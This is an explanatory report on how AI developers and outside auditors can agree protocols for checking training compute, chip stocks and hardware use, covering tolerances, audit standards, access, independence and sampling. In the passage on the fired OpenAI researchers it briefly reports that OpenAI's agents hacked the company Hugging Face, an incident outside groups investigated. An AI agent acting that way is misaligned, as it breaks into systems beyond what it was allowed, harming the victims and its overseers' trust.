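# How developers and outside auditors can agree procedures for auditing AI training compute and chip stocks

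## What an audit of training compute and chip stocks must establish

An audit of AI compute, or computing power, is an outside check on what an AI developer reports about its computing hardware and the work that hardware does. Governments and researchers are interested in compute because the most capable AI models need enormous amounts of it, and because it is easier to inspect than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips take up space, draw power and come from very few factories. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, puts one manufacturer's share of the most advanced AI chips at approximately 90%.

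Suppose a developer declares that it has 100,000 accelerators and carried out one large training run over the past 90 days. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium chip. An outsider would need more than a visit to the building to believe this declaration. A visitor could see racks of running machines, but not whether the developer rents more elsewhere, how heavily the machines on site were used during the 90 days, or what they were used for.

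### The units

A cluster is a set of accelerators connected by a fast network so that they can all work on one job. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, under a stated rule on what counts. A GPU-hour is one accelerator reserved or running for one hour. It measures time, so converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the job reached.

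Suppose all 100,000 chips are Nvidia H100s. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a large job might reach 40% of that. The run used 100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 million GPU-hours, so its training compute was 216 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the job had reached only 30% of peak speed, the same GPU-hours would have yielded 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Real fleets mix chip types, so an auditor must convert them into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent.

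The term "training" also needs a careful definition. In pretraining, typically the longest and most expensive stage, the developer trains a model on a very large body of data. Post-training then adjusts the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Inference means running a model, for instance to answer a customer, so rollouts are also a kind of inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for regular public reports on compute, classifies them as "internal inference". An auditor who added up only the jobs labelled "training" could therefore leave out rollouts and arrive at a total that is far too low, even if everyone reported honestly.

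### Stock, training compute and use

The declaration contains claims about stock (how many accelerators the developer holds, and where), training compute (how many FLOP the run used) and use (what the chips were doing, including those outside the run). Evidence for one claim only partly supports the others.

A perfect count of the chip stock gives only an upper limit on training compute. At full theoretical speed, 100,000 H100s can do about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The compute used for training could be anything up to that amount, including zero if the chips sat idle or served customers the whole time.

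The count also depends on whether chips are attributed to their owner or their user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from a research group that tracks AI computing, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use the full capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. An auditor who counted only the chips Anthropic owns would miss all of these, and an auditor of SpaceX might wrongly assume that SpaceX trains on them. "Stock" therefore has to mean chips that a party owns or controls, and auditors of different companies have to avoid counting the same chip twice.

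Published chip counts are not much help to an auditor. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 550,000 chips at the newer Colossus 2 site and notes that the number comes from a post by the chief executive, not from a filing. The company's June prospectus had reported 220,000 chips brought online. Both figures may have been right when they appeared, since the site was growing, but an auditor would want stronger evidence than a post.

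Suppose instead that the auditor confirms with certainty that the training compute was 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That total is consistent with 100,000 chips running for 90 days or 50,000 running for 180. The developer could also have done a second run somewhere else. A claim of "one large training run" implies that there was no other, and an auditor can only support that by accounting for all the chips that could have done another.

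A sound record of use has the same gap. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) distinguishes checking that the compute auditors can see is allocated as claimed from checking that no compute is hidden from them. His best guess is that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs both checks. In the *Summary* of its research on verification, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt, similarly treats tracking chips and ruling out large-scale training as separate goals, because most chips that run AI models can also train them.

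How much an auditor can learn about what chips are used for depends heavily on how close the auditor can get to them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, argues that a data centre training its own successor looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. That is close to true for a satellite, but less so for someone with instruments next to the machines. MIRI points out that large-scale training needs heavy communication between chips, and that verifiers who had sampled a site's ordinary workloads could learn which patterns of power and network activity are innocuous. MIRI also concedes that such indirect methods are hard to make robust against an operator who wants to defeat them.

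There is also no settled list of claims about use. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, suggests some: that certain compute does only inference, that it serves one specific model, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo calls the list "not canonical" and asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most. This request is commercial as well as technical, but it needs an answer. Some tools can test several claims and others only one, so someone has to choose the claim before building the tool.

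### Missed violations and false alarms

An auditor can miss a violation by accepting a false declaration, or raise a false alarm by disputing a true one. False alarms can occur even when everyone acts in good faith, because chips go out for repair, jobs crash and restart, and two sets of records may end the month at different hours. The two sides therefore agree on a tolerance, the largest gap between declaration and measurement that they will accept.

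A tolerance that is reasonable for an inventory can be too loose to rule out a training run. For this developer, a 5% gap comes to 5,000 accelerators. At the speed assumed above, 5,000 H100s working together would do 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days, and the full cluster would do it in about three. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed legal duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also pass a threshold for revenue or research spending.

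A tighter tolerance causes more false alarms. Dean and Larsen imagine a disclosure every two weeks, or 26 a year. If an honest developer faces a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^26, or about 74%. At 1% per check, it is still 23%. An audit protocol therefore needs a way to resolve a discrepancy before anyone treats it as a breach.

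Dean and Larsen want every disclosure to include the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. This is a good requirement, though a single rate could mislead. A rate estimated from clerical mistakes applies to honest developers, but it may be unrelated to the chance of missing a deliberate omission, which a developer would choose because it is hard to find.

### How much the parties trust each other

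Which of the two errors is worse, and how much evidence is enough, depends on who is checking whom.

In a voluntary disclosure, the company invites the auditor, decides what to show, and mainly risks its credibility. It has some reason to be accurate if it wants customers or regulators to trust its reports, but it can also narrow the terms or end the arrangement. Dean and Larsen therefore recommend moving compute reports into channels where misreporting carries penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that developers file under California's SB 53 and later use financial disclosures or direct regulation.

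When companies have a legal duty to comply, the threat of penalties can replace some of the technical evidence. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American law, suggests that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute if the government is willing to punish violations harshly, though it still favors giving auditors extensive internal access. MIRI thinks some tools it describes for treaties would be overkill domestically, since domestic companies tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break the law.

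Export controls impose a legal duty of a different sort. The government mostly wants to know where the chips are and who can use them, and may care little about the size of a training run. Outsiders already do some checking of this kind. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the consultancy is the third-party security consultant, with approval from the US Department of Commerce, for the GPU section of Shaheen III, a supercomputer at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. The firm sells this service, so its paper is better evidence that the role exists than of how well it works.

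Rival states will not trust an auditor chosen by the other side, and no court has authority over both. Anthropic said in June that "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Quartz, 2026). The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that audits between rival states would require hardware that detects tampering, and joint audits of that hardware and its software to give confidence that neither contains a secret backdoor. Experts disagree widely on whether this is feasible. The board's estimates range from tens of millions of dollars and two years before production at scale to total impossibility.

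Some of the claims could be checked sooner than others, however. MIRI says that inspectors could start visiting data centres to count chips almost immediately, if permitted, but that remote location checks need better protection because a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and fake its position. Rival states could probably start verifying chip stocks well before they could establish how the chips are used.

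### Why the question became practical in 2026

Researchers had been working on verification since at least 2020, and in 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for it. In late July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves.

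The statement did not call for a slowdown at that time or describe the tools. The signers would have struggled to agree on them. In comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he did not know what form the tools should take, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design them voluntarily before the government stepped in.

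*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei called the first step key to verifying any commitment on pace and immediately committed Anthropic to it. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This access would put them in a good position to audit compute, but they would still need agreed procedures for which records to compare and how large a discrepancy to accept. An Anthropic badge also does not by itself give them access to data centres that Anthropic rents.

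The November proposals by Lifland and by Dean and Larsen for compute allocation disclosures come closest to an audit design. These disclosures are regular reports, checked by an outside auditor, on how a company divides its compute between research, customers and other work. They are still only proposals, and Lifland gives his confidence in the argument as "medium". In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) reviewed the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that month and found a variety of proposals but no clear rules.

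In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Such bills had largely stalled in Congress, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September seems to have fallen short of what employees get, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. This is thezvi's interpretation rather than an audit finding.

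The second essay also contains a claim that an auditor could try to test. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, while smaller research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Counting Anthropic's chips would not test this, because the count would be the same either way, and there is no finished model whose training compute anyone could total. The auditor would need evidence of what the chips did during those weeks, on rented clusters as well as owned ones, and would first have to agree with the company on where a small research run ends and pretraining begins.

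## What developer and auditor settle before the first inspection

The audit protocol is the written agreement on what the auditor may do, measure, see and report. Both sides should sign it before anyone visits a data centre, because afterwards each side knows which reading of a vague term helps its case.

### Findings or a conclusion

The developer and auditor first choose whether the auditor's report will present findings or give a conclusion. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards accountants in many countries follow, has a separate standard for each.

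In an agreed-upon procedures engagement under ISRS 4400, the client and the practitioner agree on a list of procedures. The practitioner carries them out and reports the findings. A finding is a fact that someone else could check, such as "we located 98,000 of the 100,000 serial numbers on the list". The practitioner gives no opinion on whether the declaration is right, and so provides no assurance.

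In an assurance engagement under ISAE 3000, the practitioner decides how much evidence is enough, checks the declaration against set criteria and gives a conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner states that the declaration is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a material error.

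Agreed-upon procedures suit a first compute audit better than an assurance engagement. Assurance under ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria, and developers and auditors have yet to settle what counts as training or how to convert one chip into another. Nobody knows the methods' error rates either, so an auditor who gave a conclusion would be vouching for more than the evidence supports. ISRS 4400, the standard for agreed-upon procedures, also requires procedures to be worded so that they can't be interpreted in different ways. For example, "Scan every accelerator in halls A to D and list the serial numbers missing from the register" is specific enough, but "Review the inventory" is not.

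The drawback is that the developer helps choose the procedures and can avoid inconvenient ones. Readers may also wrongly conclude from a list of clean findings that the developer has no problems. One remedy is to list in the report any procedure the auditor asked for and the developer refused.

The confidence a later audit could give depends on the auditor's access and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a developer's safety and security. The table shows the parts relevant to compute. The costs are rough estimates, which the paper describes as very uncertain.

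| Level | Duration | Evidence on compute | Could it reveal an undisclosed training run? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's own statements | No | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Compute allocation records, samples of training logs | No | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed compute accounts, continuous monitoring | Major runs, if the accounts are adequate | Several million dollars a year |
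| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the hardware itself, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Even relatively small ones | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They also expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust, so a developer could pass an AAL-2 audit without anyone checking its training compute.

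A compute audit doesn't have to go through these levels in order, since it covers much less of the company. An auditor can count chips in a building on an agreed date without any of the technology that AAL-4 would need. The protocol should still name the standard it follows, because "limited assurance" means different things in the two systems. Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

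### What the declaration covers

The scope clause lists every legal entity and every address, including warehouses, repair depots, laboratories and buildings still under construction. It also needs a test of control for subsidiaries and joint ventures, such as majority ownership or the power to decide which jobs run. Without this test, a developer could honestly leave out a half-owned venture, and the auditor's count would omit its chips even if everything on the list was counted correctly. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from accurate findings about part of it.

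Rented capacity needs its own clause in the protocol. The cloud company has to sign the protocol too, or at least agree in writing to admit the auditor and release its records. For a long lease of a whole cluster, the parties can list the chips by serial number. When the developer rents by the hour, the physical chips may change from one job to the next, so it makes more sense to declare GPU-hours for each provider. The owner and user should each name the other in their declarations to prevent double counting.

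The term "one chip" is ambiguous because each of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators is a package containing two pieces of silicon, called dies. A rack of 72 packages holds 144 dies, so a developer that counts packages and an auditor who counts dies will disagree by a factor of two. Converting to H100-equivalents creates a similar problem, because manufacturers often advertise a peak speed that is double the speed for ordinary arithmetic and applies only when half the numbers in certain calculations are zero. The protocol should include a conversion table with one figure for each chip model and the number format it assumes. It should also state whether failed runs, small experiments and reinforcement learning rollouts count as training.

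The declaration describes one moment, but a count takes days. Suppose a developer receives 3,000 chips a week and the auditor needs five working days to visit every site. If the protocol says only "October", the two sides' totals can easily differ by thousands of chips. A cut-off at a stated hour in a stated time zone solves this problem. A chip that moves on Tuesday night could also be counted twice, on Tuesday at one site and on Wednesday at another. To prevent this, the developer either stops moving chips during the count or logs every movement so that the auditor can work back to the cut-off.

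The developer also has to know which records to keep before the period starts. For chip stock, these include purchase orders, delivery notes, the asset register, and repair and disposal papers. For training compute and use, they include workload logs, cloud invoices and power readings. The usual failure is that a scheduling system deletes its logs after 30 days and nobody changes the setting before the auditor arrives to check a 90-day run. As it produces each batch of records, the developer can also give the auditor a commitment, which is a cryptographic fingerprint that lets the auditor detect later edits without revealing the contents.

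### Notice and access

A long notice period lets the developer arrange escorts, safety briefings and customer consent, but it also leaves time to move equipment. Most protocols could reasonably combine routine visits at, say, ten working days' notice with a small number of visits at 24 hours' notice, to sites the auditor picks from the list. If the clause specifies only "reasonable notice", the two sides may not discover that they disagree about what is reasonable until the auditor arrives at the site.

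Arms control treaties also distinguish routine inspections from challenge inspections, which a state requests because it suspects a violation. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. They note that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron, and they suggest that anomalies in compute data should trigger inspections automatically. Automatic triggers could also help in a commercial audit, where an auditor who wants next year's contract may hesitate to accuse the client. A rule such as "any unexplained movement of more than 500 chips permits a visit" lets the auditor inspect without making an accusation.

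The protocol should specify whether the auditor may only walk through a room or may also open racks and scan labels, and whether photographs are allowed. In a shared building, it should also cover locked areas belonging to other tenants. For access to systems, it should specify who runs the queries. If the developer's staff export a file, the auditor can check only what they exported. The auditor gets better evidence from a read-only account, or from writing a query and watching someone run it.

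The auditor's access should match the claim being checked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how, under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked every truck that left the gate. They were looking for one banned type of missile, and the gate was a good place to find it. A chip count likewise requires access to the server halls and loading docks, but not to the model weights. Inspecting an entire lab would raise much harder secrecy problems.

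### Tolerance and 2,000 missing chips

If the developer and auditor set the tolerance for chip stock at 0.5%, 500 of the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could go unaccounted for. At the training speed assumed there, 500 chips would need about 579 days to do 10^25 FLOP, so they could be used only for a fairly slow hidden training run.

The clause that sets the tolerance should also say how to apply it. Missing and surplus chips should not cancel out. If the auditor cannot find 2,000 declared chips but finds 1,900 undeclared ones, the totals differ by only 100 chips, or 0.1%, although 3,900 entries are wrong. The clause should also say whether the tolerance applies to the first count or only to discrepancies the developer cannot explain. Applying it to unexplained discrepancies is more practical, provided that the protocol says what evidence an explanation needs.

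Suppose the auditor scans every site and cannot locate 2,000 of the declared chips, or 2%. At this stage the shortfall is still only a discrepancy, even though it is four times the tolerance and the missing chips could do 10^25 FLOP in about 145 days.

The auditor's first step is to copy the asset register and the log of chip movements. Only then does the developer get the list of missing serial numbers, since someone who saw the list first could write paperwork to match it. The auditor also rechecks the count, because the mistake may be the auditor's own. Over the next 30 days, the inquiry might go like this:

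| Explanation | Evidence the auditor accepts | Chips explained | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner misread some labels | A second scan | 240 | 1,760 |
| Chips were away for repair | Receipts sent directly by the manufacturer | 900 | 860 |
| Chips moved to another site after the cut-off | A visit, and a check that the other site had not declared them too | 460 | 400 |
| The register listed some chips twice | Records of replaced circuit boards | 100 | 300 |

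The developer corrects its declaration to 99,900 chips, of which 300, or 0.3%, are still missing. This is within the tolerance, so the inquiry closes. The auditor should still report the original 2% and each explanation, because readers couldn't tell from the final 0.3% alone how poor the register was. It also matters where the 300 chips were, because missing chips scattered across twenty halls probably reflect bad bookkeeping, whereas 300 from a single delivery could be a working cluster somewhere else.

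If the manufacturer instead confirms only 300 of the 900 repairs, 900 chips, or 0.9%, remain missing. Brundage and colleagues recommend quick escalation and independent mediation when the two sides disagree about access. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Under agreed-upon procedures, the auditor would draw no inference and would report that 900 chips were missing and that the developer produced no receipts for 600 of them.

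Whoever relies on the report then has to decide what to do about the missing chips, and it is better to agree on this beforehand. One cautious rule would be to assume that the chips trained at full theoretical speed for the whole period. For 900 H100s over 90 days, that adds about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to the developer's total. The developer would then have a good reason to find the chips, and nobody would have to prove bad faith.

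### Reports that expire

The reporting clause covers who receives the full report, who sees a shorter version, what the developer may redact and how long it has to respond. Without this clause, the developer can quote a flattering sentence from a confidential report, and the auditor has no right to correct any misleading impression.

The developer and auditor should also agree when the findings stop being valid. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. A large delivery or a new data centre would be enough to invalidate a chip count, so a report that was accurate in October could be quite misleading by March.

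New hardware can make the procedures outdated. A new chip may have no entry in the conversion table, or its rack may be sealed for liquid cooling so that nobody can read the labels. If the protocol has no revision clause, the auditor may keep applying it to the older machines while a growing share of the stock goes unchecked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the 1997 chemical weapons inspection rules still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A sensible clause would require a revision whenever a new chip type passes, say, 1% of the stock. The parties would also revise the protocol after a rehearsal.

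### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most voluntary audits, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. These audits can still have value, but the auditor has a financial reason to please the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

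Assurance work under ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to be independent, but ISRS 4400 does not. Under ISRS 4400, the practitioner must state in the report whether the terms of the engagement or other rules require independence. Anyone who uses ISRS 4400 for a compute audit should therefore write an independence requirement into the protocol.

Auditors' independence is harder to secure when the work requires expertise, because the people best able to read a training log could earn far more at the company they are auditing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior machine learning engineers at frontier developers at $500,000 to $3 million. Counting chips requires less of this expertise than analyzing training runs, which is another reason to start with it.

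The conflict of interest is even more direct when the developer might buy the auditor. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This may not matter much for Goodfire's assessment, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. But when outsiders rely on an audit, the protocol should require both sides to disclose takeover talks.

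In treaties between states, the choice of inspector depends on the number of parties. In Andersson Sundén and colleagues' data, bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. The researchers favor a purpose-built international body for a multilateral AI treaty, partly because a government would find it harder to dismiss that body's findings as politically motivated.

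Control over publication can matter as much as control over payment. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

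These terms would work reasonably well for a chip count, since an auditor can check an employee's remark about a storage room by inspecting the room. They would work less well for a remark about what a cluster ran last spring, because the only other evidence may be in logs that the company controls.

### What staff may tell the auditor

Employees know things that no register contains, such as which hall had its network rewired in August. These employees are often technicians and cluster administrators, and some work for the cloud company. They need to know what they may tell auditors without risking their jobs.

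Anthropic has told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. A written list of exceptions is good practice, but withholding model architectures could hamper a compute audit, because one way to estimate training compute starts from the model's size and design.

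OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The company and the researchers disagree about whether they broke the rules on sharing information. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside safety groups METR and Redwood Research when they investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face.

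OpenAI first said that an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct in the handling of confidential research, but did not say what the information was (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). On 9 October it added that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns (statement reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling extended beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

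The researchers dispute this. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's report, Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he heard that the reason was how he communicated with METR, but he got no details and nothing in writing. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

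The fired OpenAI safety researchers maintain in an open letter that they acted within the working norms of the time and talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI защити решението да уволни трима изследователи по безопасността на изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian report that relays CNBC's account of the letter, says the researchers also urged OpenAI to stop developing models that would be harder to monitor and control.

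The public record does not show who is right. Part of the disagreement is about the use of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak says he communicated with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher METR had contracted for the investigation, on Signal as well as on OpenAI's internal Slack. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited disappearing messages as a reason for the dismissals. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. Korbak now wants companies to set clear rules for how staff deal with auditors.

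A compute protocol can list the topics that staff may discuss with the auditor and name one channel whose messages both parties keep. It can also commit the developer not to punish employees for truthful answers on those topics, and send alleged breaches to someone other than the manager whose records the auditor is checking. The auditor should choose whom to interview, since the developer could otherwise offer only people who know very little. The protocol should also give employees a confidential way to report hidden chips, because they may not want to do so in a channel their employer can read.

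### The White House accord and state law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. National Law Review describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, has an internal team check those controls, and brings in an independent external auditor or evaluator to test whether they work. An independent board committee oversees both sets of reports.

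The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and leaves out most of what a protocol has to settle. According to National Law Review, it has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, which methods to use or whether to publish the results. Its controls concern how models behave, and a company could satisfy all four layers without letting anyone count its chips. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, but none of the four assessments concerns compute.

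State law could eventually turn some of these choices into duties. Illinois SB 315 would do this more directly, by requiring developers to undergo audits. California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, dealt mainly with auditors, and would have made them enroll with the state before carrying out audits that other state laws require, and let the public report misconduct. A general duty to audit safety practices may not cover hardware, so the parties should check whether the law in force when they sign mentions compute. They should also check its rules on choosing an auditor and publishing the results, since the protocol cannot override them.

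### Antitrust risk

An agreement between one developer and one auditor to count chips does not restrict anyone's business. The antitrust risk arises when competing developers agree on a limit for the auditor to check. Amodei's proposals for coordination between companies include limits on training compute. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat a joint promise to slow development as a restriction of output under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade.

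If a court classifies an agreement as a "naked" restriction, one whose only purpose is to restrict output, the agreement is illegal per se, and a safety justification is unlikely to save it. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the rule of reason and weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Holland & Knight contrasts companies that agree to slow down together with companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables, which looks much safer legally. Existing safe harbors, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection, so a shared limit on training compute may need government involvement or new legislation.

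Developers can still cooperate on measurement, since a common conversion table or format for workload logs need not restrict how much anyone trains. They should be more careful about sharing the results, because details of chip stocks and training schedules would be valuable to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues note that information can spill over between companies that share an auditor. The protocol should therefore keep each client's data with a separate team and bar the auditor from passing figures between competitors. If the government sets a common limit, each developer's detailed results can go to the government alone.

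## Counting the chips and confirming where they are

Chip stock is probably the easiest of the three claims to check, because a chip is a physical object with a serial number and someone paid for it. The audit resembles a warehouse stocktake. The developer lists its chips, and the auditor compares the list with the paperwork and then inspects some of the hardware in person. This shows whether the listed chips exist, but finding chips that the developer left off the list takes other methods.

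### The declaration and the records

Suppose the developer in the earlier example declares its 100,000 H100s as of midnight on 31 October. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the chips fill 12,500 servers.

| Site | Installed chips | Spare or stored chips | Total | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centre | 64,000 | 800 | 64,800 | 8,100 |
| Rented data centre | 32,000 | 400 | 32,400 | 4,050 |
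| Warehouse | 0 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 350 |
| All sites | 96,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 12,500 |

Most developers own several chip types and would need a row for each type at each site. Each row also needs a list of serial numbers, because an auditor can't check a total against an individual machine. The developer hands over the whole list before the auditor chooses what to inspect.

The auditor then tests the totals against the records with a balance equation:

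opening stock + receipts − disposals = closing stock

A first audit has no verified opening stock, so the auditor starts from zero and adds up every chip the developer has ever received. If the purchase and delivery records show 103,200 chips and the disposal papers account for 3,200, the closing stock should be 100,000. At the next audit, three months later, the first count becomes the opening stock. If the developer has since received 39,000 chips and disposed of 1,400, the auditor should find 137,600.

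The auditor can use the equation to detect chips that entered the books and later left without a record. If 700 chips had gone abroad this way, the auditor would find only 136,900. But if the developer leaves a delivery out of both its receipts and its closing stock, both sides fall by the same amount and the equation still balances. The auditor should therefore get the receipts from the sellers as well as from the developer.

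Matching a developer's chips to the chipmaker's sales records can be difficult, because the chipmaker often doesn't know the final buyer. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user. Unless each of them records serial numbers, the auditor can match only quantities.

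Irregular paperwork can help the auditor decide which chips to inspect. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, found high-value chip shipments that had suspiciously round import values and no recorded weight, insurance or freight cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Such irregularities may be clerical errors, but an auditor who finds them in a delivery file has good reason to inspect those chips in person.

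The auditor needs to check disposals as carefully as receipts, because a chip the developer has written off may still work. The auditor can ask the buyer of a sold chip to confirm its serial number. If chips were scrapped, the recycler can supply a list of their serial numbers, and the auditor can watch some of the destruction.

### How many chips to inspect

Scanning all 100,000 chips would take a long time, so the auditor may prefer to inspect a random sample. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with containers of uranium, and a formula from nuclear safeguards gives the sample size:

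n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items on the list, d is the number of missing items the auditor wants to be able to detect, and β is the accepted chance that the sample includes none of them. If the auditor inspects n items, each missing item has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all d are left out is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The exact chance is slightly lower, so the formula gives a sample at least as large as needed.

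For 100,000 chips, 1,000 missing and β = 5%, the formula gives 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1000)), or about 299 chips. An auditor who asks to see 299 randomly chosen chips has a 95% chance of asking for at least one that isn't there. The sample has to grow quickly if the auditor wants to detect smaller losses:

| Missing chips out of 100,000 | Sample for a 5% chance of missing them all | Sample for a 1% chance |
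|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 500 | 597 | 917 |
| 100 | 2,951 | 4,501 |
| 10 | 25,887 | 36,904 |

The size of the fleet has little effect on the sample needed. For a developer with a million chips, 1% of them missing, a sample of about 300 would still be enough.

The formula doesn't estimate how many chips are missing. If an honest developer has mislaid 300 chips, which is within the 0.5% tolerance, a sample of 299 would include at least one of them about 59% of the time. The auditor should therefore treat a missing chip as a discrepancy to resolve, and enlarge the sample or count every chip.

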